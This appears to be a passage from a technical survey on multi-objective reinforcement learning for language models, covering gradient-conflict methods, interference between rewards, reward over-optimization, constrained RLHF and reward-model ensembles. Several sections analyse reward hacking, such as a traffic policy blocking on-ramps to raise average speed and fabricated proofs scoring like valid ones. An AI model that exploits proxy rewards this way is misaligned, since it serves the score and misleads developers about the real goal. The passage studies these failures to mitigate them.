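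Some methods protect one objective at the expense of another. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides a robot's reward into task rewards and regularizers, which act as soft constraints. When their gradients conflict, it changes only the regularizer's. *GTA* (2025) trains a language model to classify text with a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss, and drops the supervised loss whenever their gradients conflict. If A had priority in the example, changing only g_B, by removing its conflicting part, would give the update (4, 1), and dropping g_B would give (4, 0). Either update would raise A's gain from 12 to 16, but B would lose 3 points with the first and 4 with the second, instead of 2.

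### Is a plain weighted sum good enough?

Yu and colleagues expect gradient conflict to do damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, its objective gains less than the gradient predicts while the other loses more. They do not consider conflict alone harmful, since the plain sum of the gradients still improves the total. They prove that, under these conditions and with a large enough step, one PCGrad update reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary update. In multi-task reinforcement learning, they report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches.

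The other proposals also reported strong results. Chen and colleagues found that GradNorm matched or beat an exhaustive search over weights with only one setting to choose, and Navon and colleagues reported the best results to date on several benchmarks. But *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects gradients in random order, and the paper takes the importance of that randomness as a sign that the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be harmful. Its own method, CAGrad, searches near the average gradient for the update that gives the largest gain to the objective that improves least.

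Two papers from 2022 challenged the use of specialized methods for multi-task training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with simply adding the losses, on three sets of image tasks and on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum when training included standard single-task techniques, such as penalizing large parameters or stopping early.

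They attribute the plain sum's poor results on Meta-World in earlier work to a lack of reward normalization. The specialized methods were also slower. On CelebA, an image dataset with 40 labels to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours per run, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods helped by reducing overfitting. Without regularization, the plain sum and most of the other methods quickly brought the training losses on CelebA close to their minimum, so conflicting gradients can't have been the main obstacle. The specialized methods mostly delayed the point at which test performance began to decline, much as a penalty on large parameters does. Kurin and colleagues describe overfitting as only a partial explanation and do not rule out settings in which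 a plain sum would do worse. They also prove that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses. In the two-parameter example, it multiplies g_A by 1.25 and g_B by 3.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether specialized methods improve the trade-off itself. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the weight on French. For French and Chinese, every specialized method, including PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm, ended at a point that the plain weighted sum could also reach. In most runs, the weights the methods assigned barely changed during training.

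French and Romanian gave a different result because the data included only about 610,000 Romanian examples, compared with 41 million French ones. A weighted sum split roughly 30/70 gave the best test results in both languages at once. The specialized methods produced nearly equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues also show how a new method can appear better than it is. When they imitated researchers who try only three learning rates, the choice of those rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as the random seed did, so averaging several seeds would not reveal a poorly tuned baseline. Computing separate gradients for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Making the network four times as deep slowed training by a similar amount and improved results on both languages.

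The two critiques are defenses of different versions of the weighted sum. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient with proper regularization, while Xin and colleagues found that the weights matter and developers have to search for them. Searching takes much more compute with six tasks than with two, so a method that finds reasonable weights in one run could be useful even if it never improves the trade-off.

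Neither result transfers directly to a bundle of proxies for a language model. Translation and image models learn from fixed datasets, but a policy in reinforcement learning generates its own training data and may stop sampling the responses that a harder proxy would have rewarded. Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, but each of their robot tasks had its own reward, whereas a bundle applies several rewards to the same response.

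### A method for preference data

Some recent work on language models assumes that gradient conflict is the problem. For example, *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) argues that adding a gradient for user preferences to one for accuracy and completeness can damage the model's core abilities.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* tests this idea with RACO, a version of CAGrad that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Ordinary CAGrad can move too far toward the objective with the smaller weight, so RACO limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the developer chose.

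One experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary. With unequal weights, a plain weighted loss generally improved the favored objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Across five weight settings, RACO also had the best trade-off curve on both models tested (4 and 8 billion parameters). These scores measure how strongly a model prefers the better response in held-out pairs, not the quality of the summaries it writes.

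A second experiment did compare written responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. GPT-5.1 judged the responses and was instructed to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with two other methods across four models. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%.

The experiments covered a range of weights, which makes them a fairer test than a comparison with one equally weighted baseline. But RACO's convergence theorem makes a lasting advantage harder to explain, because it shows that RACO converges only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and plain training on that loss can converge to the same points. RACO's advantage must therefore come from reaching a better one of these points or from making faster progress before training ends. Some of it may also come from tuning, since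 RACO has an extra setting for the strength of the correction, and its value differed between groups of models.

### Nine algorithms on language models

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing algorithms in reinforcement learning on language models. Five of them combine the rewards, and four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the gradients. The study did not include PCGrad or CAGrad. It covered the six datasets described earlier and nine models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion.

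The table shows results on IFEval for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As before, "helpfulness" is a capped word count.

| Algorithm | How it combines the objectives | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal, fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | Adjusts reward weights during training | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | Adds weight to objectives below a required minimum | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
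| Tchebycheff | Adds weight to objectives far below their best score so far | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Applies a rule like MGDA's to rewards | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Takes the shortest average gradient | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Balances gradient sizes | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Maximizes the product of gains | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Adjusts weights by how fast each loss falls | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

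Two algorithms failed outright. Tchebycheff produced one-token responses, and PAMA produced maximum-length responses. None of the four gradient methods beat equal weights on all three objectives.

Lu and Jiang also tried other fixed weights, and one of these runs supports Xin and colleagues' argument. With weights of 55% on helpfulness, 25% on instruction following and 20% on conciseness, the plain sum scored 0.99, 0.61 and 0.96 respectively. It nearly matched MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness and scored 0.07 higher on instruction following.

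### How often joint training interferes

For the main comparison, Lu and Jiang trained three small models on MATH-500 with rewards for correctness, conciseness and clarity. They ran the nine algorithms and their own weight controller, COVER, on each model. All 30 runs used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, without clipping.

Interference, as defined earlier, occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and correctness was always the objective that declined. It occurred in eight of the ten runs on the Qwen2.5 base model and in all ten on the instruction-tuned version. One of the two exceptions on the base model was PAMA, which never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, interference occurred only with the plain sum with equal weights. With GRPO, it occurred in 21 runs, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

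These counts depend on the definition's threshold of 15% of an objective's range. Lu and Jiang chose this threshold because it separates the runs they had already observed, in which correctness lost at most 11% of its range when trained alone and between 23% and 45% when trained jointly. A different threshold could change whether milder cases count, such as PAMA on the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model, where accuracy fell by only 0.04 and the responses hardly changed.

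Three larger models showed similar declines. Accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.50 to 0.38 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.51 on a Ministral model of the same size. Qwen3-8B-Base again improved on everything, with accuracy rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of math problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another.

The problem also appeared outside mathematics. On MBPP, fewer programs passed their tests as the programs became shorter. On XSum, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794. Coverage lost almost half its value in the first ten steps and fell sharply again near step 100. These two rewards conflict almost by design, since a summary of four safe words can score well on faithfulness and badly on coverage.

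### Training on one objective at a time

Accuracy might have declined in these runs simply because reinforcement learning is unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone and compared the results with joint training under equal weights.

| Rewarded objective | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final conciseness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.020 | 1.000 |
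| Accuracy | 0.594 | 0.535 | 0.597 |
| Clarity | 0.483 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| Conciseness | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| All three | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.969 |

Final accuracy was 0.535 after training on accuracy alone and 0.359 after joint training. About half of this 0.176 gap already existed when each run reached its peak accuracy. The rest arose later, as accuracy fell by 0.141 in joint training and by 0.059 in training on accuracy alone. Instability can therefore explain some of the decline in joint training, but less than half of it.

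The other two runs show how each companion objective affects accuracy on its own. Clarity training ended with an accuracy of 0.134, far below 0.535 but above the starting value of 0.020. Part of the early gain may come from formatting. Both rules require a boxed answer, so clarity training can raise accuracy without improving the model's mathematics. Conciseness training ended with no correct answers.

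Training on accuracy greatly raised clarity and cut the average response length by about half. The conciseness score still fell to 0.597, because it starts at its maximum by definition and cannot rise. Training on accuracy therefore helped clarity and conciseness more than training on either of them helped accuracy.

The joint run ended with nearly perfect clarity (0.99) and responses averaging 113 tokens, about a fifth of the length in the accuracy-only run. The two companion objectives seem to have harmed accuracy in different ways. Responses in the clarity-only run averaged 1,020 tokens, just under the limit of 1,024, so its late loss of accuracy cannot have come from short answers.

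### Interference without gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of objectives, which has the same sign as the gradients' inner product. Across the three small models, the cosines were mostly positive or zero and approached zero as training continued. A method like PCGrad, which changes gradients only when their cosine is negative, would have had little to correct.

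If every pair of gradients had a nonnegative inner product, a small enough gradient step on the weighted sum could not lower any objective. The declines must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. Large steps and AdamW are possible causes, as they were for the covariance rule's failures. A gradient estimated from a few training prompts may also point in the wrong direction for the test problems, and a few steps with strongly negative inner products could do damage even if most inner products were positive. Lu and Jiang did not separate these causes. Their result complements Yu and colleagues' point that conflict alone need not do harm, because accuracy declined with little measured conflict.

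Another possible cause is *gradient starvation*, in which one dominant feature takes over the gradient and leaves little for the others. Lu and Jiang tried an existing remedy that penalizes large logits. Even the weakest penalty they tested produced gradients about 2,500 times their normal size and made the model choose tokens at random. The same thing happened when accuracy was the only objective, so the experiment shows that this penalty was unsuitable but doesn't settle whether starvation is a cause.

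### Why models differ

To explain why the Qwen3 models usually avoided interference, Lu and Jiang turn to the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. Let V be the average scalarized score and V* its highest possible value. The condition requires that, for some positive number μ,

½ |∇V|² ≥ μ (V* − V)

The gradient can then be zero only at the highest score, so training can't get stuck at a lower one. But if μ is tiny, the gradient can be almost zero even when the score is far below its maximum.

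Suppose there are two possible responses, a good one that scores 1 and a bad one that scores 0. If the good one has probability p, then V = p, and the slope of V with respect to the log-odds of the good response is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, even though almost all the possible improvement remains. An ordinary gradient method moves very slowly from there, whereas the idealized update behind the covariance rule adds the same amount to the log-odds at every step.

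Lu and Jiang derive a formula for μ in a language model:

μ = (1/2B) · [s* γ p*/(1 − p*) − 2B σ_max]

Here p* is the probability the model gives to the best response, s* is that response's score, and B is an upper limit on the size of any score. The quantity γ is larger when the gradients from a response's tokens reinforce one another, and σ_max is the largest effect a parameter change can have on the logits. On this account, a model that already produces excellent responses fairly often can keep improving on the whole bundle, while another may stall at responses that satisfy only the easy objectives. Even a large μ would not rule out interference, because the condition concerns only the combined score.

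This explanation has barely been tested. Lu and Jiang report no measurement of μ for any model and say that some of the terms it depends on require too much computation. They tried a training method based on an approximation of the theory, but it did not produce the gains they hoped for.

The formula's own assumptions also make μ negative. The proof assumes that no token has a probability above 1 − ε until the policy is optimal. If the best response has L tokens, p* is then at most (1 − ε)^L, and p*/(1 − p*) is at most 1/(Lε). By definition, γ is at most ε√(2L) σ_max, and s* is at most B. The first term in the brackets is therefore at most √(2/L) B σ_max, which is smaller than the 2B σ_max that the formula subtracts. When μ is negative, the inequality holds for any model, because a squared gradient is never negative. The theorem as stated therefore cannot be used to distinguish a Qwen3 model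 from a Qwen2.5 model, though the idea that rare good responses slow learning may still be right.

The published results allow a rough check of that idea. If a high initial probability of good responses protected a model, the models with the highest starting accuracy should have declined least. The Ministral model started at 0.74 and declined, while Qwen3-8B-Base started at 0.31 or 0.49, depending on the problems, and improved. Starting accuracy is an imperfect substitute for p*, because the best response must also be concise and clear.

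Response length follows the pattern more closely. Qwen3-8B-Base still produced about 650 tokens per response at the end of training, while responses from the other four large models had shrunk to about 100. In the one Qwen3-1.7B-Base run that showed interference, responses fell to about 210 tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the two algorithms with the highest final accuracy, Lagrangian and Tchebycheff, produced responses three to four times as long as COVER's. Models may therefore differ mainly in how far the conciseness reward can shorten their reasoning. Researchers could test this by repeating the joint runs with a fixed minimum response length and checking whether accuracy still falls on the Qwen2.5 models.

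## When correlated proxies stop tracking the goal

All the proxy scores in a bundle can rise together while performance on the goal they stand for gets worse. No proxy interferes with another in that case, so the training scores don't reveal the decline. Researchers first measured this kind of decline with a single proxy.

### The proxy point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, optimized a policy against one of these, and tracked the large model's "gold" score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. During reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

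R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, so a larger β means an earlier peak. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early.

A proxy's proxy point is its value when the goal peaks. Some proxies have no such point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant. It ranks every response correctly, so selecting responses by it never lowers the goal. Optimizing other proxies hurts the goal almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO. As the proxy reward rose, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at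 step 45. If accuracy ever peaked, it did so within the first 30 of 476 steps. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

### Why one proxy's limit depends on the others

With several proxies, the value at which one becomes harmful can depend on the values of the rest. Suppose the goal depends on two proxies as follows:

U = A + B − ½(A² + B²) − 0.5AB

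Both proxies start at zero. Raising either one helps at first, but the squared terms make too much of it harmful. The last term makes each proxy more harmful when the other is high, which could happen if both encourage longer replies. For a fixed B, the best value of A is 1 − 0.5B, which is 1 when B is 0 but only 0.5 when B is 1. The best combination is A = B = 0.667.

Suppose a developer trains on A alone to find A's limit, and B rises by half a point for each point of A. Substituting B = A/2 gives U = 1.5A − 0.875A², which peaks at A = 0.857. If A responds to B in the same way, training on B alone gives a limit of 0.857 for B.

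| Policy | A | B | Goal U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on A alone, stopped at the peak | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.643 |
| Both proxies at their separately found limits | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.612 |
| Joint best | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Bringing both proxies to their separate limits is worse than training on just one of them.

The correlation between the proxies affects the separate limits but not the joint best, as long as training can reach every combination of scores. If A and B were uncorrelated, B would stay at 0 while the developer trained on A, and the separate limit would be 1. If B rose as fast as A, the separate limit would be 0.667, the correct value. Separate limits can also be too low. If the last term were +0.8AB, so the proxies strongly reinforced each other, the separate limits would be 3.33 and the joint best would be 5 for each.

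### The first experiment with two proxies

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, was the first to study over-optimization with a combined reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words and phrasing of the generated line match the original. The other was an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

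As a stand-in for the goal, they averaged six other text measurements. Three compare the output's wording with the human line, and three measure the output's variety and length. When they trained on METEOR or intent alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, using data from all these runs, and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the two proxy points they had found separately. No run had reached that peak, and each run had rewarded only one proxy, so they had to estimate the effect of raising both from the fitted surface.

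Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that the correlation between the rewards strongly influences the proxy points. Their experiment shows that the limits can differ when proxies are optimized jointly rather than separately, but it used only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation. As the toy example shows, the limits can differ even for uncorrelated proxies if the goal depends on their combination.

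They also chose the evaluation score because it rises and then falls as each reward increases, not because it reflects human preferences. The experiment therefore tests what to do about over-optimization once it occurs, but it cannot show how often people would notice a decline.

### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight keeps pushing a proxy after it has reached its limit. Moskovitz and colleagues instead used *constrained training*, in which the developer specifies values for the proxies and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reach them. The problem takes the form

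max over π, min over μ: V_0(π) + Σ_i μ_i (V_i(π) − θ_i)

Here V_0 is the average score on a main objective, V_i is the average score on proxy i, and θ_i is that proxy's limit. The *Lagrange multiplier* μ_i is the proxy's weight, which rises while the proxy's score is below θ_i and falls while it is above. If the score must equal θ_i, the multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. If the score only has to reach θ_i, the multiplier stops at zero, and optimizing other proxies can still raise the score above the limit.

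They compared several versions, all based on the PPO algorithm.

| Method | Main objective | Requirement on the two proxies |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance from the limits | None beyond the objective |
| All-PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum | Stay at or below the limits |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Reach at least the limits |
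| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Equal the limits |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. The intent score drifted above its limit with μ-PPO, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both proxies below their limits but scored lower, probably because its training was less stable. The fixed-weight methods used the best weights from ten preliminary runs, as many as the constrained methods needed to find their limits, so the comparison was fair to them. ξ-PPO also held up better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long.

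ξ-PPO gave better results with the joint limits than with the separate ones. Lowering the limits by 10% sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and raising them by 10% led to over-optimization. A 10% change is larger than it sounds because it moves the intent limit by about 0.05, while the intent scores plotted for the single-proxy runs span only about 0.06. The results therefore don't show how precisely a developer needs to know the limits.

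Finding the limits took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within one run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients. With two proxies, it keeps three candidate pairs of limits, trains the policy to each pair in turn, and measures the evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair, first trying one on the opposite side of the other two. The search performed well after 256,000 training steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final one took about 1.4 million. However, the range of achievable limits was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good. In one run, the search settled on a local maximum and missed the best pair on the fitted surface.

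All of these methods require measurements of the goal, or something close to it, during training. They can also oscillate. The usual convergence guarantees apply to the average of the policies and multipliers over the run, but developers deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a method designed to make the final policy converge.

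### Holding a proxy still does not hold the goal still

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested constrained PPO on a larger model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used it as a baseline for training a 7-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. The constraint kept the proxy near its limit, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy's value alone may not reveal when over-optimization begins. Each run used only one proxy, so they did not test joint limits.

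This result exposes an assumption behind proxy points, which the toy example makes by treating the goal as a function of A and B. Two policies can have the same proxy scores and serve the goal very differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring as a form of compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Even after a constraint has fixed the scores, the policy can still move among responses with the same scores.

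Dai, Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the kinds of responses the policy writes instead of limiting its score. Their method penalizes tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. They paired responses from the policy with responses from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same response in each pair. The two models agreed 76% of the time when the policy's response contained none of these unlikely tokens, and 58% when it contained some.

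Constraints can still stop one proxy from improving at another's expense. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on grade-school math with short answers as the main objective and correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
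|---|---|---|
| GDPO, with no constraints | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards combined before normalization | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, each reward normalized first | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constrained PPO | 89.1% | 328 |

Adding constraints to ordinary GRPO did not protect correctness. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends on the multipliers, so raising one constraint's multiplier can shrink the contribution of the other rewards on prompts where that constraint varies. Normalizing each reward separately removes this effect, so a larger multiplier enforces its own constraint more reliably.

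### Safe RLHF: an intentional asymmetry

A constraint can also express a priority between goals. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

R is the score from a reward model for helpfulness, C is the score from a *cost model* for harmfulness, and d sets how strict the limit on average cost is. For a fixed multiplier λ, the constrained objective amounts to training on R − λC. While the average cost is above the limit, λ grows, and the cost penalty can eventually outweigh any gain in helpfulness. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and training concentrates on helpfulness. A fixed weight would keep rewarding extra safety at the same rate, even for a model that already refuses too much.

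The limit only makes sense if the cost scale has a meaningful zero. Comparisons between responses don't provide one, because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore also asked their annotators to label each response safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give safe responses negative scores and unsafe ones positive scores. The annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

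Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set that included many prompts designed to elicit them. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the constraint, because each round used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

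Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed weights on harmlessness is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In the ideal case with a KL penalty, the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for some fixed weight λ, so an untested weight might have matched Safe RLHF. The automatic adjustment would then mainly be a way to find that weight. However, Moskovitz and colleagues caution that training with the multipliers fixed at their ideal values may not reach the ideal policy in practice.

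The limit applies to average cost, so many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai, Pan and colleagues initially applied the limit to every response, but relaxed this to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later alternatives. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

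Developers can also reverse the priority. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximizes safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. In a small test where the policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt, both scores rose, and helpfulness ended almost exactly at the required minimum. The paper also shows that multipliers, like fixed weights, interact through the covariance between scores, so tightening one constraint can loosen or tighten another.

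### A correlation that breaks under optimization

Proxy points show where a proxy fails but not why it seemed trustworthy beforehand. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the behavior of a *reference policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy that has passed its proxy point but still earns more true reward than the reference policy is over-optimized but not reward hacking.

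One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. The true reward is shorter travel time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, travel time tends to fall as average speed rises. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, so cars on the highway moved quickly while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving gave no information about it.

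Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy remains useful if the policy stays close enough to the reference. Let p be the proxy's improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The improvement in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) [p − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy is from the reference policy. It is one less than the average, over the new policy's behavior, of how many times more likely that behavior has become. The theorem assumes the new policy only does things the reference policy could also do.

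Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the bound is −0.43, so the true reward may have fallen. In idealized training on a normally distributed proxy, χ² equals exp(p²) − 1, where p is the proxy's rise in standard deviations. The bound then falls to zero when p reaches about 1.34 for r = 0.8, or about 0.74 for r = 0.5. The true reward may well continue to improve after that, but the correlation no longer guarantees that it will.

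This approach requires less knowledge of the goal than searching for proxy points does. A developer can estimate r before training, for example by asking people to rate a sample of the starting model's responses.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward, with a smaller penalty when r is higher. This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, χ² penalizes large departures much more heavily. Each time the new policy produces a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, it adds 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. Second, the penalty compares the situations the two policies reach, as well as their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, insulin doses slightly below the reference policy's at each step eventually led to dangerous glucose levels.

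The second change makes no difference for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for tool use and long conversations. The table shows true reward in two of their five environments, with each method at its best penalty strength.

| Training | Diabetes treatment (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
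| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on individual choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on individual choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | Same as above |

In the diabetes simulation, nearly all the benefit came from comparing situations. For the language model, replacing KL with χ² improved the score by only 0.13, less than the 0.27 standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward in that experiment. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

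Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee too weak and train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. Their lower bound on the improvement is

r p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

For r = 0.8, p = 1 and χ² = 2, the new bound gives 0.20 instead of 0.19. Both bounds become positive when p² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so the new bound does not let a developer rule out reward hacking any further from the reference policy. In one small idealized update on the proxy, χ² equals p² to first order, so the second term vanishes and the true reward improves by r p, which agrees with the covariance rule. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

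Both theorems also apply to a bundle if we treat its scalarized score as the proxy. Suppose two proxies with equal variance each have a correlation of 0.6 with the goal, and the developer adds them with equal weights. If the proxies' errors are independent, the correlation between the proxies is 0.36, and their sum has a correlation of 0.73 with the goal. If the proxies share many of their errors and the correlation between them is 0.8, the sum's correlation with the goal is 0.63, barely better than either proxy alone.

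## Reward-model ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble combines several reward models for the same goal. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose an ensemble has K members, each member's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by K²:

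Var(ē) = (1/K²) [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Suppose each ensemble member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. If the errors are independent, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.6, averaging five reduces it only to 0.68σ² and averaging ten to 0.64σ², and no number of members brings it below 0.6σ². The effective number of members, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as K correlated ones. With ρ = 0.6, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

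Shared errors can make a panel of models equivalent to a much smaller number of independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges made mistakes at similar rates but independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

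Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these answers may be defensible, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

The choice of standard matters because noise in it looks like an error that all the members share. Researchers often use a stronger model's score in place of true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that if this score has independent noise with variance τ², the noise adds τ² to every variance and covariance of the members' measured errors. With an error variance of σ² = 1, a correlation of ρ = 0.6 and τ² = 0.5, the measured correlation would be 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Two standards with independent noise would solve the problem, but they are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, their rankings had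 a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Why optimization finds the shared error

Each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a private part u_j. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, c has variance 0.6 and each private part has variance 0.4. Assume neither part is correlated with true quality. By the covariance rule, a small training step on one member's score raises c by 0.6η and that member's private error by 0.4η. A step on the average of five members raises the average private error by only 0.08η but still raises c by 0.6η.

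The ensemble does not slow the growth of the shared error. Shared error accounts for 60% of the growth in total error with one member and 88% with five.

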